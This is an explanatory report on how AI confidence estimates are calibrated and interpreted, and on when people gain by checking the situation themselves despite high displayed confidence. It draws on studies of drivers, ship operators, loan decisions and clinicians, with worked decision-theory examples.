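# Human judgement and the sense of control when an AI shows how confident it is

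## What does an AI's confidence estimate say, and what does it leave out?

A car might advise its driver to switch on self-driving mode and show "90% confident" beside the advice. The 90% is a confidence estimate, a system's estimate of how likely a particular piece of its advice is to be correct. The car is acting as a decision support system, which advises a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems in diagnosis, and ships' officers use them to decide when to take over from an autopilot. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020) put a scenario like the car example to 40 adults in an online survey. Their paper, *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, defines a confidence measure in much the same way, as an expectation that a piece of advice will prove correct or incorrect.

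The 90% has no clear meaning until someone decides what counts as correct. Success could mean that the car finishes the trip without the driver touching the wheel, or only that it finishes without a crash. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes this point about weather forecasts, where someone has to choose how much drizzle still counts as "no rain", and that choice is partly a value judgement. A manufacturer that counts only crashes as errors could honestly display 99% for the same car on the same road where a stricter manufacturer displays 90%.

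The estimate also differs from the system's overall accuracy, which is the share of all its advice that turns out right. Suppose the car is right on 95% of trips. That average covers both dry motorways and unlit lanes in sleet, whereas a confidence estimate is supposed to reflect the conditions of the current trip. Accuracy figures are easy to understand, as van der Waa and colleagues note, but they convey little about a single piece of advice.

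### Calibration

One trip cannot show whether 90% was the right number. The car copes or it doesn't, and on a single case, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, only a confidence of zero or 100% could match the result exactly. The test needs many cases. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results: of all advice given at 90%, 90% proves correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

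P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y the true answer and P̂ the stated confidence. To check it, testers sort past advice into groups by stated confidence and count how much of each group was right. With invented figures for 400 trips, the result might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Pieces of advice | Correct | Share correct | Stated confidence is |
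|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 6 points too low |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% | right |
| 90% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 8 points too high |

This car is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%. A common summary figure, the expected calibration error, is the average of the gaps, weighted by group size. Here it is (100 × 6 + 100 × 0 + 200 × 8) / 400, or 5.5 percentage points.

Drivers can hardly run this check from their own experience. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates the idea with ten cases at 70% confidence, where seven correct answers count as calibrated and four as miscalibrated. Ten real trips would show very little. If the trips are independent, even a perfectly calibrated system gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and it gets four or fewer right about 5% of the time. A reliable check takes hundreds of cases at each level of confidence,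 which is more than a driver has, though a manufacturer may have enough.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a confidence estimate is useful. The car in the table was right on 300 of 400 trips, or 75%. Suppose the manufacturer replaced its display with one that shows 75% on every trip, whatever the weather. The calibration error would fall from 5.5 points to zero, because 75% of the advice is correct, but the display would be useless for deciding about any particular trip. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) describes a classifier that ignores its input in this way as "perfectly-calibrated but useless". *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) uses the terms sharpness or refinement for the missing quality, which is roughly how far the estimates separate the safe cases from the doubtful ones. Anyone who hears that a system's confidence is calibrated should therefore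 ask how much it varies.

Even a display that does vary can hide large differences among cases given the same confidence. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated cancer test that assigns some patients a risk of 60%. Sixty per cent of them do have cancer, but that could mean everybody in one half of the group and only 20% of the other half. They found such hidden differences in modern image and language networks, most notably on data unlike the training data. Similarly, half the trips for which a car displays 90% might be on dry roads, where it never fails, and half on wet roads, where it fails one time in five. The display shows 90% in both conditions, even though the driver can see whether the road is wet.

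### Where the number comes from

In most neural networks that sort cases into categories, the confidence value is a by-product of the sorting. The network computes a raw score for each possible answer, and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If "switch on" scores 2.2 and "leave off" scores 0, the shares are about 0.9 and 0.1, and the car displays 90%. This calculation doesn't check the figure against what happened on real roads. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared confidence values with results and found that the networks of that time were markedly overconfident.

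Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant. Engineers choose the constant that best fits the confidence values to the results on cases kept back from training. With a constant of 2, the scores above become 1.1 and 0, and the 90% confidence falls to 75%. The advice stays the same. Whether the correction should lower or raise confidence depends on the model. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image networks were underconfident on familiar kinds of picture. For one of them, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

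Other systems take a vote. If 90 of 100 decision trees (simple models, each a chain of yes-or-no questions) favour "switch on", the confidence is 90%. A system can also look up similar past cases and count how often the same advice was right, and a language model can simply write a percentage into its answer. So two cars may both display 90% but have arrived at it in very different ways. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that most of these measures serve users badly because researchers designed them to show developers how a model performs, which is different from what a driver needs when making a single decision.

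### What the number omits

A confidence estimate of 90% doesn't show, on its own, which features of the situation produced it. Light traffic may have outweighed the rain, or the system may have given the rain no weight at all. A driver who sees a cloudburst ahead would want to know which. Watching the number change is a poor way to find out, because small changes in the input can raise or lower a network's output score in ways that people find hard to predict, as van der Waa and colleagues report.

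The number also leaves out anything the system cannot sense. Höltgen argues that every probability rests on a chosen part of the available information. His example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped women by other characteristics could have given her a different number, and both numbers could have been calibrated. A car's estimate also depends on the information used, which comes from its cameras, radar and laser sensors. These sensors are better than human eyes in some respects, but they can also be wrong in ways a driver would not be. *Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* mentions false alarms that lead to emergency braking. If the driver knows that a street festival has closed the next junction but the car has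 no data on it, the 90% estimate stays the same.

A system's calibration may not hold when today's case differs from the cases used to calibrate it. Hekler and colleagues tested this with pictures that had artificial damage at five levels of severity. The newer networks' raw scores held up surprisingly well, because damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy and these networks had started out too cautious. The corrected scores did not hold up. For a network named EVA, temperature scaling at the two worst levels of damage left a larger calibration error than no correction, by 0.018 and 0.034. Votes among several models may be more reliable. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 comparison in which groups of models kept their calibration on shifted data while rescaled scores fell short. For language models, *CALIBER*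 (2026) reports better calibration on question sets outside the training material but still describes the problem as challenging. Unless the designers add a separate warning, a displayed 90% looks the same on a familiar kind of road and on one the system has never encountered.

A confidence estimate also leaves out how bad an error would be. More data would not help, because that depends on the user. Höltgen gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day causes a person 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3. If p is the chance of rain, carrying the umbrella causes 1 − p units on average and leaving it at home causes 3p, so it is worth taking whenever p exceeds 25%. Someone who minds getting wet more has a lower threshold for the same forecast.

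The same calculation applies to the car. Suppose the tedium of needless manual driving counts as a loss of 1 unit and a failure in self-driving mode counts as a loss of C units. Switching on self-driving is then worthwhile when the confidence exceeds C / (C + 1). If a driver sets C at 3, the threshold is 75%, and the displayed 90% is high enough to switch on. If the driver sets C at 100, perhaps because a child is in the back seat, the threshold is about 99%, and the same 90% is a reason to keep driving manually. This assumes that the estimate is calibrated for trips like this one, which the driver usually cannot check.

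### Situation awareness and reliance

A driver can fill some of these gaps by looking at the road. Researchers who study pilots, drivers and nurses call the result situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. These three levels come from a model that Mica Endsley published in 1995, which *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes as the dominant framework in fields from aviation to healthcare. *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* explains that understanding, in this model, always relates to a person's goals. At the first level, the driver notices spray behind the lorries. At the second, she understands that the spray is hiding the lane markings, which matters because the car steers by them. At the third, she expects the markings to disappear completely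 at the roadworks two kilometres ahead.

In that scheme, a confidence estimate belongs with the third level because it is a prediction, but the driver gets it without the perceptions and understanding that would normally support a prediction. She can accept or discount the estimate, but she can't correct it because she doesn't know what it already includes.

Reliance is acting on the system's advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. All three are behaviours, while trust is a state of mind and does not always match behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust without a matching increase in their use of the system. The definitions are also slightly unfair to the decision maker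 because they depend on whether the advice turns out to be right. A driver who follows well-calibrated advice at 90% will overrely on one trip in ten, even if her policy is sensible.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available evidence. A driver who taps "on" without looking at the road may therefore be showing automation bias even when the car is right. If the system is usually right, counting wrong decisions will miss most of these cases.

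### Sense of control, actual control and autonomy

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that people who want to see the situation for themselves may be trying to keep a sense of control and autonomy. That phrase can mean more than one thing, and researchers don't separate the meanings consistently either. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers on how people interact with computers. They found writers using "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably for the experience of causing an outcome, material influence over it, and the experience that it fits one's values.

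The sense of control, which psychologists study as the sense of agency, is the feeling of directing an action and its effects. Actual control is the ability to change the outcome. A driver may feel in control while turning a wheel that the computer has disconnected without her knowledge. Her passenger may feel no control even though he could stop the car with an emergency button he has never noticed. A display that lets people watch the road through the car's cameras could strengthen their sense of control without giving them any more ability to change what the car does.

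Autonomy is deciding and acting on reasons and values that one endorses as one's own. In self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, it is one of three basic human needs, and it doesn't require doing everything alone. As Bennett and colleagues describe the theory, people can take in parts of their surroundings and make them their own. A driver can therefore hand over control autonomously if she has considered the matter and agrees that the car handles this stretch of road better than she does. If she hands it over only because her employer fines drivers who don't, she acts with much less autonomy, even though she taps the screen in the same way.

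The philosopher Gerald Dworkin added the condition of procedural independence, which Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, summarise as a concern with how people come to identify a desire as their own. A driver might sincerely want self-driving mode and still fail to meet this condition if a flashing countdown beside the 90% had produced the wish. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues accept that people give up some autonomy whenever they use a convenient service, and they think the aim should be to decide when to give it up and in what form. They worry that overconfidence in the system or weariness will lead people to stop acting for themselves without ever deciding to. A driver has delegated a task if she decides before setting out that the car will take the motorway, but not if she has merely got out of the habit of reading the screen.

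## Do people still want to see the situation when they trust a high confidence value?

In the discussion section of their 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues claim that people still want to see the situation when they trust a high confidence value. They base this on interviews with ship operators and the online survey about a self-driving car. The researchers asked people whether they wanted information about the present situation only in the survey, but the interviews give reason to interpret those answers with care.

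### Interviews with ship operators

The operators supervised dynamic positioning, an autopilot that holds a ship in place with its thrusters. A mistake can let a tanker drift, tear loose from an oil rig and spill its cargo. The decision support system predicts how far the ship will have drifted in 15 minutes and advises the operator either to stay at his workstation or to do other work elsewhere. *ICM*, by van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, describes the system in more detail.

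The researchers described three ways to compute the system's confidence in a prediction: the case-based method, which looks up similar past cases; the softmax score; and Platt scaling, which is related to temperature scaling. The operators chose a favourite and then explained each method in their own words. They explained the case-based method best but preferred softmax. They said that judging confidence is hard in their work, so they expected a good measure to be complicated.

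When the operators saw explanations of particular predictions, their preference shifted, and on average they favoured explanations that referred to past cases. When the interviewers asked for an ideal measure, several operators described the case-based method. Others wanted to add softmax to it because they thought past cases alone were too simple to be accurate.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018) appear to report the same interviews in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, with some differences. They state that there were only five operators. Three leaned towards a method in which a second model learns to predict when the first is right, so softmax was not the favourite here. Two saw no use for a confidence measure because they thought a system should show correct predictions or none. All five believed they had at least a basic grasp of every method,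 but the interviewer and a machine learning expert disagreed with them about the two more complex ones.

In both accounts, operators favoured a measure they understood less well than the alternative. What people say they want from a confidence display can differ from what they can use, and the survey recorded only what people said.

### The survey of 40 people

Van der Waa and colleagues recruited 26 men and 14 women through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each $0.45. The participants had to imagine they had used a self-driving car for several years. It drove perfectly in most situations but could not manage alone in some unspecified others. The car gave its advice, with a confidence value, on a familiar road.

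Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important three kinds of information were in deciding whether to follow the car's advice: an understanding of how the car computes its confidence, their own past experience with its advice, and predictions about future conditions such as the weather. Past experience scored higher than understanding the computation (p < .001), and so did predictions (p = .004), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if people had no real preference. Past experience and predictions did not differ significantly. The three items did not include the present situation.

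It did appear in the other task, where participants ranked five versions of the advice. One version had no additional information. The other four added

- a general summary of past experience,
- the same summary with a specific past case in which the advice had been wrong,
- the aspects of the current situation that played a role in the advice, or
- predicted future conditions that could affect the outcome.

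The researchers tested all ten pairs of the five versions. The last two columns of the table add two standard corrections for running so many tests, which the paper does not report.

| Preferred version | Over | p | Survives Bonferroni | Survives Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General past experience | No information | < .001 | yes | yes |
| Present situation | No information | < .001 | yes | yes |
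| Future conditions | No information | .001 | yes | yes |
| General past experience | Specific past failure | .001 | yes | yes |
| Present situation | Specific past failure | .006 | no | yes |
| General past experience | Future conditions | .019 | no | no |
| Specific past failure | No information | .023 | no | no |
| Present situation | Future conditions | .045 | no | no |
| Present situation and general past experience | (no clear order) | not significant | – | – |
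| Future conditions and specific past failure | (no clear order) | not significant | – | – |

The ten tests need a correction because chance alone can produce low p-values. If people had no real preferences and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one result below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, so only results below .005 count as significant. Four comparisons meet this threshold, and only one of them involves the present situation, comparing it with no information.

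The Holm correction gives the same protection against false alarms but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/10, the next with .05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The preference for the present situation over a specific past failure remains significant, since .006 is below .05/6, or about .0083. The next value, .019, is above .05/5, so the procedure stops there. The preference for the present situation over future conditions is not significant under either correction.

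The test found no significant difference in rank between the present situation and general past experience. The sample was 40 people, so this is weak evidence that the two mattered equally.

### Does the survey support the inference about control?

Van der Waa and colleagues write that participants preferred to know about current circumstances even when the confidence was high and they said they trusted it. The researchers suggest that people may want to judge the advice from their own observations "in order to maintain a sense of control and autonomy". They conclude more firmly that a confidence measure cannot replace a person's own judgement and that designers should build it to support that judgement.

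The paper mentions high and trusted confidence only in its discussion. The results section gives no figures for how much participants trusted the value, and the paper reports no comparison between high and low confidence. Readers therefore cannot tell whether, as confidence rose, the wish for information stayed the same or decreased without disappearing.

The option that people ranked was also an explanation of the advice, perhaps that traffic is light and the surface is dry, rather than a view of the road itself. This report calls such an explanation transparency because it shows what the car took into account. A driver might want it so that she can compare it with what she sees on the road, or she might just like to have a reason. The survey could not separate these two motives because it used written scenarios, which gave people no road to look at.

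Van der Waa and colleagues did not report any measure of whether participants felt in control. All five versions of the advice left the decision to the driver, so the driver had the same actual control in each. The sense of control could still have varied, but for this they cite an encyclopedia entry on the need for autonomy, and their data provide no direct evidence about it.

Two of the rankings fit the explanation poorly. A general summary of past experience did as well as the present situation, although it gives the driver nothing to observe for herself. A simpler explanation for why both did well is that people prefer advice that comes with a reason. The specific past failure ranked low, although someone who wants to form her own judgement should value an example of the advice going wrong. Participants preferred the same summary without it, and that preference survives both corrections.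 Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. They still think a display should include contradictory cases, because people tend to ignore them.

The inference about control may be right, but this survey did not test it. A test would need to vary the confidence level, record how much each person trusts the AI and how much in control they feel, and let people choose whether to look at the situation.

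### What people consult at high and low confidence

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) varied the AI's confidence level. In the study, 288 people recruited online accepted or rejected loan applications and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. Every application listed eleven details about the applicant and the loan. Most participants also saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and a note that it had been right on about 83% of test cases. Of these, the 192 who also saw an explanation ranked the loan details, the AI information and the explanation by how important each had been to their decision.

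At low confidence, the applicant's loan details came first, and the AI information and the explanation tied for second. High confidence drew people towards the AI, moving its information ahead of the explanation, but the loan details still came first.

Cau and Spano also split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Both groups put the loan details first, so the preference was not confined to people who enjoy such thinking. Second place is less certain. Both groups put the explanation second and the AI information last, which is hard to reconcile with the split by confidence, where the AI information was never significantly behind the explanation.

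The order may also depend on the task. Cau and Spano compare their results with an earlier study of stock trading, in which the data ranked first at low confidence but tied for first with the AI information at high confidence. They attribute this difference to people seeking more guidance from an AI when the decision is more uncertain. The AI information did not rank above the data in either study.

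These rankings are still statements about what mattered. The decisions changed much more. All participants judged the same eight applications in the main session, and those with AI advice followed it at these rates:

| AI's confidence | AI's advice | Share of participants who followed it, case by case |
|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 90.4%, 85.4% |
| High | Wrong | 85.4%, 72.9% |
| Low | Right | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% |
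| Low | Wrong | 72.1% |

On average, people followed high-confidence advice about 84% of the time and low-confidence advice about 61% of the time. They also rated the high-confidence cases as easier, by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The extra reliance was a mistake in these eight cases, because the advice was right in two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano deliberately included many errors to see whether people would follow them. A practice round had the same mix, and participants saw the right answer after each decision. This gave them some chance to notice that high confidence meant little, though eight cases are very few to learn from.

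The confidence figures were also unusual, with low values running from 9% to 43% even though there were only two possible answers. If 9% were the probability that "accept" is correct, the AI should have recommended "reject". Cau and Spano had converted a measure of the model's uncertainty into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a probability of being correct, and they list the lack of calibration as a limitation. The study is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a number labelled as confidence than of how they would respond to a calibrated probability.

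The 85% who followed one piece of wrong, high-confidence advice may have claimed to study the application and then obeyed the AI. They may also have read the application carefully and agreed with the AI, because an applicant's details can point to the wrong answer too. Cau and Spano collected rankings and decisions, which don't show how long anybody looked at an application. People may also have ranked the loan details first because that seemed the responsible answer when their job was to assess a loan.

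### What clinicians and other professionals say

In interviews, clinicians often say they want to look for themselves, but they are seldom talking about an AI they trust. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, quotes a nurse who still goes through the reasoning and applies it to "the situation at hand", but this nurse trusts AI only 50%, which is reason enough to check. In the accompanying survey, 47% of respondents agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights, while 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust. The clinicians also insisted on being able to override a recommendation, which would give them actual control without necessarily showing them any more of the situation.

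Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also questioned the accuracy of AI outputs, and wanted error rates and proper clinical validation. A radiologist complained that the software always gives an answer and never reports that it can't determine one. A confidence estimate might partly address that complaint, provided that it falls in cases the software can't judge reliably.

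Checking can also build trust. Doctors in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a paper on an AI that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, gained confidence in the AI when its output agreed with their own readings or with a radiologist's report. They had to look at the image or wait for the report to find out whether it agreed. However, one doctor said that a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays it catches, was reassuring when a result came back normal. General performance figures gave that doctor some of the reassurance that a second look would otherwise provide.

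Other clinicians want to see something about the case alongside the confidence estimate. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* quotes a chest X-ray expert who found confidence levels and heatmaps the most useful things to display. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that influenced the AI. Another expert would recheck a spot if the AI flagged something there that she had missed. She wants less than to see everything, since a disagreement with the AI prompts her to look again and the display shows her where.

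Lack of time also limits how much of the situation people want to see on a screen. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of tools that warn of a patient's decline, one doctor asked for "shades of confidence" instead of a bare score. Another worried that a slow display would distract staff from the patient. For that doctor, seeing the situation meant seeing the patient, and a screen full of supporting detail could get in the way.

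Some professionals ask for less. A participant in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* thought that a probability of 70 might be sufficient, as long as the model's estimates did not vary much. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, which covers devices that adjust their own stimulation of the nervous system, only three of twenty clinicians spontaneously showed interest in formal explanation tools. One of them asked for access to the source data, mainly for research or validation. More might have said yes to a direct question, whereas van der Waa and colleagues had presented the option to their participants and asked them to rank it.

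A small study of construction software comes closest to comparing what people say they want with what they do. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, gave ten experts two versions of a decision support system for planning a renovation. The experts said they needed full access to all the information to make their own decisions. But when the system showed how reliable its predictions were, they became more willing to make preliminary decisions and adjusted their reliance to the reliability shown. Their wish to see everything did not keep them from acting on the indicator, although the two are compatible because a preliminary decision leaves time to examine the rest later.

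## When is it worth looking at the situation despite high confidence?

A driver who looks at the road while the display shows 90% confidence may gain private information, which is anything relevant that a person knows or can see but the system does not take into account. This is a practical reason to look, even for someone who doesn't care about feeling in control.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. A formula predicts that a man will very probably go to the cinema tonight. A clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which nobody entered into the formula, so she can overrule the prediction however accurate the formula has been. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, this is safe because a broken leg is easy to establish and strongly linked to staying at home. Meehl thought that mental health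 professionals rarely have evidence this clear and should rarely if ever disregard a valid formula.

Private information can also be ordinary. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients whose readings are identical at one moment, although one is recovering and ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A system that uses only that moment's data makes the same prediction for both, but a nurse who has been with them all day could tell them apart.

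### A worked example

Suppose the car advises self-driving with 90% confidence, and that confidence is calibrated. The driver can sometimes see lorries throwing up spray beyond the range of the car's sensors. She sees spray on 5% of the trips where the advice is right and on 50% of the trips where it is wrong. She loses 4 units by following wrong advice and 1 unit by rejecting right advice, so she should follow the advice whenever the chance that it is right is above 80%.

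Over 1,000 such trips, the numbers are:

| | Spray visible | No spray | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Advice wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share right | 47% | 94% | 90% |

A driver who never looks follows the advice every time. The advice is wrong on 100 trips, so she loses 400 units, or 0.40 per trip. A driver who looks takes the wheel on the 95 trips with spray, because the advice is right on only 47% of them, well below her threshold. She follows it on the others. She loses 4 units for each of the 50 failures that came without spray and 1 unit for each of the 45 trips that she drove herself unnecessarily, for a total of 245 units, or 0.245 per trip. Looking saves her 0.155 units per trip, so it is worth doing if the time and attention it takes are worth less to her than that.

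At 99% confidence, she should follow the advice with or without the same spray, and her expected cost is 0.04 either way. The spray lowers the chance that the advice is right to 91%, which is still above 80%. If she reacted to the spray by driving manually, her expected cost would rise to about 0.07.

Repeating the calculation for other confidence levels gives:

| Car's confidence | Chance that advice is right if she sees spray | Cost per trip without looking | Cost per trip with looking | Saving |
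|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 70% | 19% | 0.700 | 0.635 | 0.065 |
| 80% | 29% | 0.800 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| 90% | 47% | 0.400 | 0.245 | 0.155 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.052 |
| 99% | 91% | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |

Looking saves the most at 80% confidence, where the driver would otherwise be undecided. It saves nothing above about 97.6%, where she should follow the advice despite the spray, or below about 68%, where she should drive manually even if the road looks clear. Decision theorists call this saving the "value of information", and it is zero whenever nothing the person might see would change what she does.

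The stronger the evidence a person might see, the higher the confidence has to be before looking becomes pointless. Spray is ten times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right, but a sign would have to be about 25 times as common to overturn 99% confidence, given the consequences of each error here. If the driver can see that the bridge ahead has collapsed, she should reject the advice at any displayed confidence, just as the clinician should after hearing about the broken leg.

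### The same display at different stakes

The driver with a child in the back seat, who set the loss from a failure at 100, had a threshold of about 99%. At a displayed 99%, her two options are therefore almost equally good, and looking cuts her expected loss from 0.99 to about 0.55. At a displayed 90%, looking doesn't help her. Even if the road is clear, the chance that the advice is right is only 94%, so she should drive manually whatever she sees. For the driver with low stakes, looking helped at 90% but not at 99%.

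Meteorologists use the same arithmetic, which they call the cost-loss model, to work out what a forecast is worth to different users. A user can either pay C for protection or risk losing L if bad weather comes. She should pay when the probability of bad weather is above C/L. A council that can grit its roads for £10,000 and expects £50,000 of damage from untreated ice should send out the lorries when the chance of ice is above 20%. If it expects £1 million of damage, it should send them out when the chance is above 1%. The first driver fits this model if she loses 1 unit on every trip she drives manually and 5 units when self-driving mode fails. She should then drive manually when the chance of failure is above 1/5, or equivalently when the chance of success is below 80%, which is the same threshold as before.

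A manufacturer therefore cannot choose a single confidence level above which all drivers can stop looking, because it doesn't know how bad a failure would be for each of them.

### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the driver knows how often spray goes with failures and that the 90% is calibrated for trips like this one, which few drivers know. It also assumes that manual driving is safe, so that rejecting wrong advice does her no harm, and that the 5% and 50% figures hold at every level of confidence.

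The most fragile assumption is that the car's estimate doesn't already account for the spray. Suppose the sensors detect the spray and the software has lowered the estimate to 90% because of it. If the estimate is calibrated for such trips, the advice is still right 90% of the time when the driver sees spray. Taking the wheel would then raise her expected loss on those trips from 0.40 to 0.90, because she would be counting the spray twice. The display doesn't show her whether the estimate already includes it.

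*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes a signal's value on its own from its marginal value, which is how much it improves decisions when added to what the decision maker already has. The paper applies this idea to what an AI adds to a person's knowledge, but the definition also covers what a person adds to an AI's. In the driving example, the marginal value of looking is 0.155. Even a driver with perfect eyesight would add nothing if she could see only what the cameras see.

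Some researchers have tried to measure how much people add. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) tests whether an idealised decision maker who already has an AI's explanations would gain from also knowing what people had decided. It would have gained in every comparison, so the people's decisions contained useful information that the explanations did not. Real people may extract much less of that information than an ideal user could. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar framework and reports that people in actual teams improved more over working alone when the AI model had more information that they lacked.

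### Why a calibrated estimate can still mislead

Private information also causes a problem that ordinary calibration doesn't fix. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person won't become less willing to act if her own confidence or the AI's rises and nothing else changes. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every decision rule that meets this condition is worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sensible guide.

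An invented set of 200 trips shows how this can happen. Before seeing the display, the driver judges for herself whether the car will cope.

| Displayed confidence | Driver's own view | Trips | Advice right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | doubtful | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| 85% | confident | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 95% | doubtful | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 95% | confident | 90 | 88 | 98% |

The display is calibrated, because 85 of the 100 pieces of advice shown at 85% confidence are right, as are 95 of the 100 shown at 95%. The driver's judgement is also informative, since the advice is right on 93% of the trips where she is confident and 82% of those where she is doubtful. But her doubts mean different things at the two levels. Perhaps at 85% she is worried about rain that the car has already taken into account, whereas at 95% she is doubtful only when she has seen something the car has missed.

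With a threshold of 80%, a doubtful driver should follow the advice when the display shows 85% and reject it when the display shows 95%. Hardly anyone would discover that rule, and anyone who did would probably distrust it. Her best common-sense rule is to follow the advice on all 50 doubtful trips, which costs 36 units, compared with 31 for the strange rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that rules such cases out, which they call human alignment. With h for the person's confidence, b for the AI's and Y = 1 for the outcome that both are judging, it requires that

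P(Y = 1 | b, h) ≤ P(Y = 1 | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′.

The condition is that if neither the person nor the AI is less confident in the second situation than in the first, the outcome must be at least as likely in the second. The person and the AI don't have to agree. The table violates the condition by 15 percentage points, because when the driver is doubtful, the car does worse at 95% confidence than at 85%. At least one common-sense rule is as good as any possible rule when the condition holds exactly, and if it holds only approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the largest violation.

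One way to meet the condition is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The doubtful driver would then see 70% instead of 95% on the ten awkward trips, and common sense would lead her to the right decision. But the car would need to know her view before it displayed a number.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in existing data from 471 people who had judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes. The higher the AI's confidence in an answer, the more people moved towards it, whatever they had thought at first. This supports the assumption about common-sense rules. AI advice improved people's performance on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best. The four tasks can differ in many ways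 besides alignment, and the researchers advise caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this up with an experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game online. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw a calibrated AI's confidence that it was red and could change the guess. In three groups, the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Players who had started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups.

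In a fourth group, the researchers showed cards with the same bias as in the worst-aligned group but recalculated the AI's confidence values to improve the alignment. This comparison is more relevant to designers, who can change the confidence values but not what the user sees. The recalculation raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence of improvement was weak for players whose first guess had been poor. Poor alignment is a real obstacle, but this evidence suggests that correcting the confidence values removes only a small part of it.

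### People often combine evidence badly

So far the driver has interpreted the spray correctly. The main objection to encouraging people to look, supported by decades of research, is that they often interpret such evidence badly. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which mentions 136 studies comparing clinical judgement with formulas. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinician. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that simple weighted sums predict better than expert intuition even when nobody has worked out the best weights.

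Looking only for exceptions, as the clinician does in the broken-leg case, can still make people less accurate. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of paper digests, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted in 1989 that a clinician who spots a rare fact can beat the formula. But they found that people were more accurate overall when they relied on the formula alone, because clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

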